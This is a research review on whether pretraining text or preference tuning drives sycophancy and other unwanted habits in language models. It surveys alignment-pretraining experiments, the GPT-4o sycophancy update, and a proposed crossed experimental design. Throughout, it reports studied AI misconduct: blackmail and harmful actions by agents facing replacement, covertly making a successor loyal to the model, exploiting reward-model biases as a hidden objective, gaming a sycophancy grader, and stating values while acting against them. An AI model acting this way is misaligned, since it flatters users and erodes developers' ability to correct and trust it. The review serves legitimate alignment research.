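In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues trained small models on text that automatic scorers had rated for toxicity, personal information or badly formatted code. They compared several ways of using the scores, including filtering. The most successful method put a "good" or "bad" marker before each piece of text, so the model learned from both kinds and learned to distinguish them. When prompted with the "good" marker, it produced far less unwanted text than an ordinary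 model. Adding markers during pretraining also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of scores.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it to explain the harm, added examples of refusals, and marked harmful passages. The resulting models complied with harmful requests less often and kept much of this advantage after further tuning on harmless data.

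Neither group then trained its models with preference labels that reward toxic or harmful answers. Ordinary preference labels usually discourage such answers, so the corpus and the labels would both reduce them. With sycophancy, the labels may reward behaviour that the corpus discourages.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, applied preference tuning after changing the corpus. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and menacing fictional machines. These documents made up 9.3% of the main corpus. They trained other models on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, research papers and film plots about an AI system facing a high-stakes choice. The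 AI behaves well in one set of these documents and badly in the other. When added throughout training, the synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one "misaligned" action, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model instead of the developers. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new scenarios.

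All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, using data from Olmo 3. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions. "At the end" means the researchers added the documents only in a final billion tokens of training. In the last column, the tuned models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO | With instruction |
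|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good conduct added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad conduct added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Adding documents about good conduct throughout training lowered the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9%. About three fifths of this difference remained after tuning without the instruction, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. The added documents also lowered the tuned models' rate on questions without matching documents, from 29.2% with ordinary text to 9.6%.

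Filtering had a smaller and less durable effect. It lowered the base model's rate by 14 points, but the difference shrank to 4 points after tuning. Tice and colleagues note that the filtered model had seen hardly any text about AI in high-stakes situations, whereas the added documents often describe an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it. If sycophancy works the same way, adding examples of people correcting each other well would help more than deleting flattery. That would fit the theory of preference tuning, in which tuning can reinforce good corrections if the base model already writes them.

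The same tuning data moved the models in different directions. The log-odds of misaligned choices fell by about 0.4 in the model trained on ordinary text and rose by about 0.4 in the model trained with text about good conduct added throughout. A fixed reward would have shifted the log-odds equally in both models on a given prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between Olmo 3's safety data, which mostly concerns toxic content and dangerous requests, and their own documents, which concern deception and power-seeking. SFT may also have made the models more alike, since they all imitated the same answers. The table reports the combined effect of SFT and DPO, so it doesn't show how much the preference pairs contributed.

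The base model's score also did not reliably predict the tuned model's. Adding documents about good conduct at the end of the base model's training gave it a nearly perfect score, but after tuning it scored slightly worse than the model that had them throughout. Before tuning, a model with documents about bad conduct added throughout training scored worse than one trained on ordinary text, but after tuning it scored better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. However, each corpus had only one training run, so chance may explain some of these reversals.

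The gains might be smaller in a well-resourced pipeline. The official Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on about ten times as much text and none of these added documents, chose the misaligned action only 15.2% of the time.

Some of the questions covered sycophancy, but the main results don't include a separate score for it. The researchers also gave the models a personality test that measures agreeableness, and the choice of corpus had little effect on that trait. Agreeableness isn't the same as sycophancy, but this result is a reason to doubt that training on stories about AI systems refusing to seize power would teach a model to correct a user's factual errors.

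### Whether the effect survives in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good conduct, trained another on 230,000 about bad conduct, and left a third without either. They then trained all three with SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, with no safety training or preference tuning.

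On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy trained on good conduct still did best and the copy trained on bad conduct did worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the two copies behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy without the documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent and used tools to carry out tasks, the three copies had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment failures more salient to the model, and so easier for later training to correct.

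Kutasov and colleagues had more encouraging results at Anthropic, where documents and stories cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. They also found a benefit from only 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems acting on Anthropic's principles, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar dilemmas. This is surprising because Tice and colleagues found little benefit from fiction, which included classic novels rewritten to give the characters a kindly AI companion. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what makes such stories work.

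They also tested whether the benefit lasts by running reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model, in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The versions trained on documents about Anthropic's principles started ahead of the version without them and stayed ahead. But the reward favoured the same conduct as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. Preference labels that reward flattery pose a similar problem.

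Another experiment fits their view that Claude fell back on pretraining because its safety training hadn't covered such dilemmas. They used the preference model from Claude's RLHF training to select good example answers, and it did worse than a language model given instructions for the task. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for these situations. Preference datasets contain far more examples of users seeking reassurance or making mistaken claims than of AI agents facing replacement, so a corpus change that reduces blackmail may have less effect on sycophancy.

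In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The remark concerns alignment training in general, but it is a reason to test any corpus aimed at sycophancy on several kinds of sycophancy, since documents about correcting false claims might not stop a model from praising bad poems.

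### Documents that change what later training teaches

The corpus can also affect what a model learns from its tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained them by a concern for affordability, and the second's by a fondness for American things. Both copies then learned from identical conversations in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in fields such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

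The method also reduced a more serious behaviour, harmful actions by agents facing replacement. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on documents explaining why an AI system should accept being replaced, then on example conversations. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, training on example conversations with written-out reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. However, the second model did about as well without the documents when it had much more example data, so the documents may mainly have reduced the number of examples it needed. Li and colleagues trained the models to imitate example answers and did not use preference labels.

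Documents can also make a model more responsive to bad incentives. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents describing a long list of supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents. It seems to have learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, and to have learned from the documents what that was. Kutasov and colleagues hoped for a benign version of this effect, in which a full description of Claude's character would let training on a few of its traits bring out the rest.

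This result matters for sycophancy because the web now contains many articles explaining that human raters reward flattery. A model that learned this in pretraining, and then learned from its preference data to exploit another weakness in raters, might start flattering users even if its own labels didn't reward flattery. Removing those articles could then reduce sycophancy without changing the labels. This is speculative, because Marks and colleagues deliberately trained their model to exploit biases, and articles scattered through an enormous corpus may have much less influence than a concentrated set of documents.

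O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to use documents to limit what a model learns from bad data. They invented a token and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave unsafely where the token appears but behave normally elsewhere. After general instruction tuning, they trained the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, then tested it without the token.

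The average rate of harmful advice was 21%, against 49% for a model with the same advice training but neither the documents nor the token. Broader misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. A similar system prompt without the documents brought no improvement, so the prompt's wording alone can't explain the result. The model also kept harmless features of the training data, such as answering in German. In this experiment, changing the text before tuning more than halved a behaviour that the tuning data directly taught.

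But the method required changing the tuning prompts as well as the corpus. It didn't work reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those used in training could bring the bad behaviour back. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a simpler method, which doesn't require changing the corpus, reduced harmful advice further and did about as well on broader misbehaviour. During training, this method adds an explicit instruction to give harmful advice, which is then removed afterwards, so the model is less likely to learn the behaviour as its default.

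### When a few later examples disagree

Documents seem to work best when the later data is ambiguous. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when some of that data contradicts the documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that ignores price, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

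The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. After instruction tuning, each copy learned from 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

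They then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. These are shifts of 4.1 and 2.6 in log-odds, much larger than the 1.2 shift that Blank and colleagues measured in Olmo 3's sycophancy after DPO. Varying the quantity of documents over a wide range had less effect than changing the mix of examples. A mixture with 10% of examples favouring each motive also weakened whichever motive the documents had taught. That mixture is more like real preference data, in which some labels reward inappropriate agreement and others penalise it.

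The contradicted model could still explain the charter and claimed to value it about as much as before. A developer who tests a new corpus by asking the model trained on it whether it believes in honest feedback could therefore get a reassuring answer even if the model flatters its users.

The method of later training also mattered. In a separate experiment with a Gemma model, imitation training on ambiguous examples produced a 34% increase in charter-following compared with a control model, but reinforcement learning without written reasoning left a difference of only 8%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew.

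These results count against the argument that pretraining has the stronger effect because it involves more data, since a tiny fraction of the later examples outweighed millions of tokens of documents. However, the documents came after the main pretraining and described an invented world. A habit that runs through trillions of tokens of human conversation may be harder to override. Most conditions also had only one training run. Late examples can override other kinds of training too. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as ten adversarial examples can undo a tuned model's safety training.

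### The missing experiment on sycophancy

No published study seems to have tested the claim directly by filtering or adding pretraining text to reduce sycophancy, flattery or verbosity and then applying unchanged preference data. The remedies Bhattacharjee and colleagues list from earlier work are fine-tuning on synthetic examples and changing the prompt, for example by having the model take a third-person perspective. Yang and colleagues proposed selecting training data more carefully but did not test this.

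The table shows how close the existing corpus experiments come to it.

| Study | Change to the text | Later training | Did later training favour the unwanted behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Marking, filtering | Fine-tuning on language tasks | No |
| Maini and colleagues | Filtering, adding, marking | Instruction tuning | No |
| Tice and colleagues | Filtering, adding | SFT and DPO | Not intentionally |
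| OpenAI | Adding | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning | Not intentionally |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Adding | SFT and reinforcement learning for harmlessness | No, it discouraged it |
| Li and colleagues | Adding | SFT | No, it discouraged it |
| Marks and colleagues | Adding | Training to exploit some biases | Yes, for those biases |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Adding | SFT or reinforcement learning on unsafe data | Yes |
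| Baines and colleagues | Adding | SFT or reinforcement learning | Yes, where examples contradicted the documents |

Tice and colleagues' models come closest in one respect, because their DPO stage follows Olmo 3's, and Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3's preference pairs increase sycophancy. The models are public, so anyone could test whether the different corpora changed how often they abandon correct answers when challenged. But the corpora differ in their content about AI, not in how they show people responding to mistakes. Even if all the models were equally sycophantic, a corpus designed to teach good corrections might still help.

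A rough calculation suggests that a corpus aimed at reducing sycophancy could matter. The documents Tice and colleagues added still lowered the log-odds of a misaligned choice by about 1.3 after tuning. If such a corpus had an equally large effect on Olmo 3, the share of correct answers the model abandons after DPO would fall from 32% to about 12%, its level before DPO. The effect could easily be smaller, since Tice and colleagues' preference data wasn't known to reward the behaviour they measured.

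Cost is no longer a good reason not to run the experiment. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch, including SFT and DPO, a small fraction of the cost of the largest Olmo 3. Adding documents late in pretraining would cost even less, because researchers could start from the same expensive base model for every version of the corpus.

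## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used open models that are small by commercial standards. OpenAI and Anthropic change the much larger models behind ChatGPT and Claude every few months, and each change is a rough experiment. If a company keeps the base model and changes the tuning, the tuning is the likely cause of any new behaviour. If it replaces the base model and an old behaviour persists, either the new base model has the same behaviour or later training has put it back.

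Outsiders rarely know which parts of a deployed system have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training data in general terms but doesn't name the base model. GPT-5 also consists of several models and a router that selects which one answers. OpenAI keeps training the router, partly on which responses users prefer. A user who finds ChatGPT less flattering than last month may be seeing the effect of new tuning, a new base model, a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the router sending questions to a different model.

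Companies have commercial reasons to disclose little. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported how well 13 of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict text, and acknowledged that publishing this helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the base models have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so the results provide no evidence about sycophancy. But such rapid change in the base models makes it harder to attribute a difference between two recent releases to tuning alone.

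### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, each with new post-training. The update released on 24–25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second account, published on 2 May, said the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably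 amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any change to the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 2 points above a correction. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the main signal has 60%, agreement scores 0.2 points higher. At β = 0.1, the ideal formula turns a 5% starting rate of agreement into 0.1% in the first case and 28% in the second.

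OpenAI's tests before the release missed the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Those reactions are some evidence about preferences, since the users apparently preferred a more sycophantic model.

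The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

This episode is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, because the previous version behaved better. It is weaker evidence that the new signal from user ratings was responsible, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions with and without it, and its early assessment was that each of the changes may have contributed. OpenAI also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account mentions a new base model, so the base was probably the same, but "fresher data" could include further pretraining.

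Thumbs ratings also differ from most preference data because users rate single answers instead of comparing two answers to the same prompt. The ratings come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias towards agreement in such ratings. The episode suggests that a change in rewards can make a large commercial model much more sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't try the same rewards on another base model, which might have changed less.

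### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the standard model's sycophancy was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

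OpenAI credits post-training for this improvement. If the test score is roughly a rate of sycophantic answers, the standard model's improvement is about 1.1 in log-odds, close to the increase that Blank and colleagues measured when Olmo 3 went through DPO. A reward against sycophancy could therefore offset an increase of that size. However, OpenAI used a sycophancy score for training as well as testing, so the model may have learned to score well with the grader in ways that matter less to users. The real-traffic results are more reassuring because they come from ordinary conversations, but they still depend on how OpenAI measures sycophancy.

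A new base model could also have contributed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, OpenAI trained no new base model from scratch between GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). If so, OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 without training a new base from scratch, which supports its explanation. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o could still have started from different existing bases, or OpenAI could have continued pretraining an old one.

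An update to GPT-5 itself gives a cleaner comparison. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's answers to users in distress. Between the default model's version of 15 August 2025 and the one released on 3 October, answers that fell short of the company's standards became 65–80% less common. OpenAI probably didn't replace the base model in those seven weeks, so tuning likely caused most of the improvement. But the measure isn't limited to sycophancy. It also covers behaviours such as recognising signs of distress and pointing people towards help.

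Anthropic's figures, collected in the research note *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), also show a large decline. On measures of sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions, the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 4.5 all scored 70–85% below the older Opus 4.1. These three models differ in size, so they probably don't share one base network. Either similar tuning or a better pretraining corpus could explain why they all improved, and the figures don't show which.

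Progress since then hasn't been uniform. Anthropic describes its 2026 model Mythos 5.1 as better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but slightly worse than Opus 5. This measure is broad, but one detail resembles sycophancy, in that Mythos 5.1 accepts users' unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A change in GPT-6 Astra would be even harder to trace to one stage of training, because OpenAI, in *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

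None of these accounts attributes a reduction in sycophancy specifically to a new base model, perhaps partly because pretraining a second base model for comparison is expensive.

Independent tests suggest that the base model helps reduce at least one kind of sycophancy. De Marez and colleagues found that model size was the main influence on factual sycophancy, so a newer and larger model may resist false claims better even if its tuning hasn't improved.

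Increasing model size is less likely to fix the uncritical personal advice that Cheng and colleagues studied. Anthropic has released Petri, an automated auditing tool it has used to compare its models with other developers' models, so outsiders can repeat some of its tests.

### Goblins across a change of base

In an unusually well-documented case, a habit of OpenAI's models persisted when the base model changed. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

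The creatures appeared mostly when users chose "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, whose instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

The instruction explained some of this, but OpenAI also compared the rewards for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for outputs on the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it.

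OpenAI thinks a feedback loop can then spread such a habit. The model mentions goblins more often because doing so earns a reward, developers reuse some of its answers as SFT examples, and the next model learns the habit by imitation. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics.

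GPT-5.5 is the most relevant case because it had a new base. Axios, in *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), identified it as the model codenamed Spud. Greg Brockman had described Spud as "a new base" and "a new pretrain" in Alex Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March and never offered it with GPT-5.5. OpenAI added an instruction against creature metaphors to Codex, its coding tool.

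Changing the base model didn't remove a habit that apparently began with a reward. The SFT data are the most likely reason, since they would have trained the new base to write about goblins regardless of what it had learned in pretraining. The old reward may also have contributed, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. Another possible source is the pretraining corpus, which could have included mentions of goblins from web pages containing ChatGPT's earlier answers.

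This means that a developer who replaces the base model but reuses old example answers may achieve little. The case is less informative about human preferences, because OpenAI doesn't say whether people had any part in the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also didn't publish a training run without that reward, so the evidence for its role is strong but circumstantial. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, so if later models mention fewer goblins, the obvious explanation will be the change in tuning, even if their base is also new.

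### Em dashes

People often treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that models learn this habit from the large amount of markdown in their pretraining corpus, and that tuning then strengthens or suppresses it. Markdown is a way of formatting plain text that uses dashes for lists and dividers. Freeburg asked twelve tuned models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, and separately compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives some of the results, along with figures for a sample of published human essays.

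| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for 5,000-word essays | 14.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 |
| Human essays, average | 3.23 |

The Llama base rate comes from four em dashes in 8,186 words. If the base and tuned models used em dashes equally often, there would be about a 5% chance that all four would appear in the base model's text, and a somewhat higher chance if em dashes tend to come in pairs. The tuned model's rate of zero is better supported, since two tuned Llama models also produced no em dashes in about 40,000 words of the main experiment. Tuning therefore seems likely to have removed Llama's rare use of em dashes, but how often the base model used them is very uncertain.

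Freeburg contrasts Llama with GPT-4.1's em dash rate of 14.03 and concludes that OpenAI's tuning amplified them. GPT-4.1's rate of 10.62 is a fairer comparison because it comes from essays of the same requested length. More importantly, OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1's base model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much its tuning added. Freeburg also uses "RLHF" to mean everything after pretraining, and even the Llama comparison can't separate preference tuning from SFT.

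There is better evidence that developers can change this habit through tuning. Freeburg cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to user preferences. The fall in em dash use from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 also happened before OpenAI introduced a newly trained base model with GPT-5.5, if The Next Web's account is right. Instructions help only with some models. When Freeburg told models not to use em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

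The markdown theory is hard to test with released models, because Freeburg can explain a high rate by saying tuning amplified the habit and a low rate by saying tuning suppressed it. Sean Goedecke attributes the habit to nineteenth-century books in the corpus instead. Pretraining matched models with and without markdown, or with and without old books, would test these explanations directly, but Freeburg notes that suitable corpora aren't available.

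### Overused words

Many explanations of AI style attribute it to human raters' preferences without testing those preferences. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which studies the overuse of emphatic self-corrections, calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source, but acknowledges that this is an inference because it didn't compare base models with tuned ones. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, made that comparison for single words and then tested whether raters prefer those words.

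In one experiment, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B each continued 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from their midpoints. The abstracts were from 2020, before AI writing was common. The tuned model used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base model, and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often, though the second figure is imprecise because the base model used "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words. Overall, the tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them significantly more often than the original human authors did.

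As with em dashes, this comparison measures the combined effect of all of Llama's tuning. Juzek and Ward argue that human feedback is the most plausible cause because nobody has shown that the other steps cause word overuse. That is a weak reason to rule out SFT, especially since GPT-5.5's goblins show how example answers can pass a verbal habit to a new model.

For the rating experiment, the researchers had the tuned Llama write many versions of the same abstracts. They chose 30 pairs of nearly equal length in which one version contained many of the overused words and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of these favoured the version with more of the overused words.

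Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but their simplest test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but its reported significance test compares the preference with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures put the preference only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, which could easily be chance.

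Even if the preference is real, it would need a lot of amplification to explain the tuned model's vocabulary. At β = 0.1, the ideal formula for a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the wordier version by about 2.6, far less than the increase for "underscore" or "nuanced". Stronger tuning, SFT, or a reward model that exaggerates the raters' preference, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found for jargon, could account for the difference.

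The result for "nuanced", the word whose use increased most, is an even bigger difficulty. People chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The experiment therefore found no sign of the preference that is supposed to have caused the word's increase. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, and they suggest that readers may have come to dislike the word because it stands out. Earlier raters may have liked it more.

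## How to test the claim for a particular behaviour

A direct test of the claim needs a crossed design, in which researchers train every base model on every set of preference labels. Christian and colleagues and Murthy and colleagues trained different base models on the same preference datasets, and Itzhak and colleagues did something similar with instruction data, but none of them compared labels that reward a behaviour with labels that don't. Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, but only on Olmo 3.

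### Setting up the experiment

1. Choose at least two base models that differ in one respect only. To test the corpus, both models need the same network, training recipe and number of training tokens.
2. Train both on the same SFT data.
3. Prepare two versions of the labels for the same preference pairs. One keeps the labels as collected, and the other balances them so that the behaviour wins as often as it loses. An optional third version reverses the labels on pairs where only one answer shows the behaviour.
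4. Tune each SFT model on each version of the labels, several times with different random seeds.
5. Give every model the same test before SFT, after SFT and after preference tuning.

Two models pretrained on different text may also differ by chance, so ideally each corpus gets more than one pretraining run. Tice and colleagues estimated a cost of $35,000 for each of their models, so two runs on each of two corpora would cost about $140,000.

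Splitting a single pretraining run near its end takes less compute than pretraining several models separately. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) created six branches that differed only in the last text before instruction tuning, then gave them identical SFT. After SFT, the branches matched on instruction following, refusals and capability, but they diverged when trained with the same DPO. Late pretraining text can therefore affect what a model learns from preference data, even when ordinary tests after SFT show no difference.

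Researchers should balance the labels separately for cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong, or the labels may still reward unwarranted agreement. They also need to check neutral-looking pairs, which can still pass on a teacher's habits. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports that removing the 30,000 Olmo 3 pairs flagged by its sycophancy probe reduced sycophancy only slightly.

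A useful check is to tune one model on the balanced labels and see whether the behaviour stays near its SFT level. If the behaviour becomes more common, the balanced data may still reward it in some form. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports a check of this kind, in which most models showed no strong preference for either of two groups' values after training on balanced data.

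### Label effect, base effect and interaction

Suppose the experiment produces these invented rates of sycophancy:

| | Original labels | Balanced labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 60% | 20% | 1.79 |
| Base B | 45% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Base effect | 0.61 | 0.81 | Interaction: 0.20 |

The label effect is the log-odds of the behaviour with the original labels minus the log-odds with balanced labels. In base A, the odds are 60 to 40 (1.5) with the original labels and 20 to 80 (0.25) with balanced ones. The original labels multiply the odds by 6, so the label effect is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. In base B, they multiply the odds by about 7.4, so the label effect is 2.00.

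The base effect is the log-odds in base A minus the log-odds in base B, with the same labels. The interaction is the label effect in B minus the label effect in A. It would be zero if the labels shifted the log-odds equally in both models, as the ideal formula predicts for a fixed reward.

In this example, changing the base lowered the behaviour from 60% to 45% but did not remove it. Balancing the labels lowered it to 20%, and doing both lowered it to 10%.

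Which base model looks more susceptible can depend on the scale. The original labels add 40 percentage points to base A and 35 to base B, but the increase in log-odds is larger for B. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, prefer log-odds because percentages make an effect look smaller on questions where a model almost always or almost never gives way.

For the same reason, researchers should calculate log-odds for each question before averaging. A model might give way 2% of the time on half the questions and 98% on the rest. If tuning raises the log-odds by 2 on every question, the overall rate rises from 50% to only 56%, which looks like a log-odds shift of 0.26. A model whose rates were all near 50% would show the full shift of 2, and the difference between the models would look like an interaction.

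Small interactions are also hard to distinguish from noise. If runs that differ only in their seed typically vary by 0.2 in log-odds, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.18 with five runs per combination. The label effects in the table would be clear, but the interaction of 0.20 could easily be chance. Testing more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

Averages can also hide differences in which questions make a model give in to a user who disagrees. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models and their training histories. In one question, someone puts peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user state the opposite opinion.

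On this question, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when the user gave an opinion. For Meta's tuned version of the same Llama 3.1 base, it rose only from 49% to 60%. More generally, a model's own preference-stage checkpoint predicted where it would give way much better than a differently tuned model from the same base did. A crossed experiment should therefore compare individual questions as well as overall rates, because a new base could leave the average unchanged but move the failures to other questions.

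### Results that would refute the claims

Researchers need to decide beforehand what counts as removing the behaviour. The table uses a threshold of 1% and assumes that the models still work as assistants and that the estimates are precise.

| Original labels | Balanced labels | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| 1% | 0.2% | Refuted | Not refuted |
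| 30% | 30% | Not refuted | Refuted |
| 1% | 1% | Refuted | Refuted |

A single working base model that shows the behaviour at a negligible rate after training on the original labels would refute the strong claim that no base can remove it. Failure with one base doesn't prove the claim, because another might succeed. Showing that a rate is negligible takes many trials, since a model that never shows the behaviour in 300 trials could still have a true rate of about 1%.

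*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that tuning with a KL penalty reweights answers the starting model can already produce. Repeating the test with a smaller β, the weight on that penalty, would therefore show how much safety margin the new base provides.

One base model with a zero or negative label effect refutes the weak claim, as long as the estimate is precise enough to rule out a meaningful positive effect.

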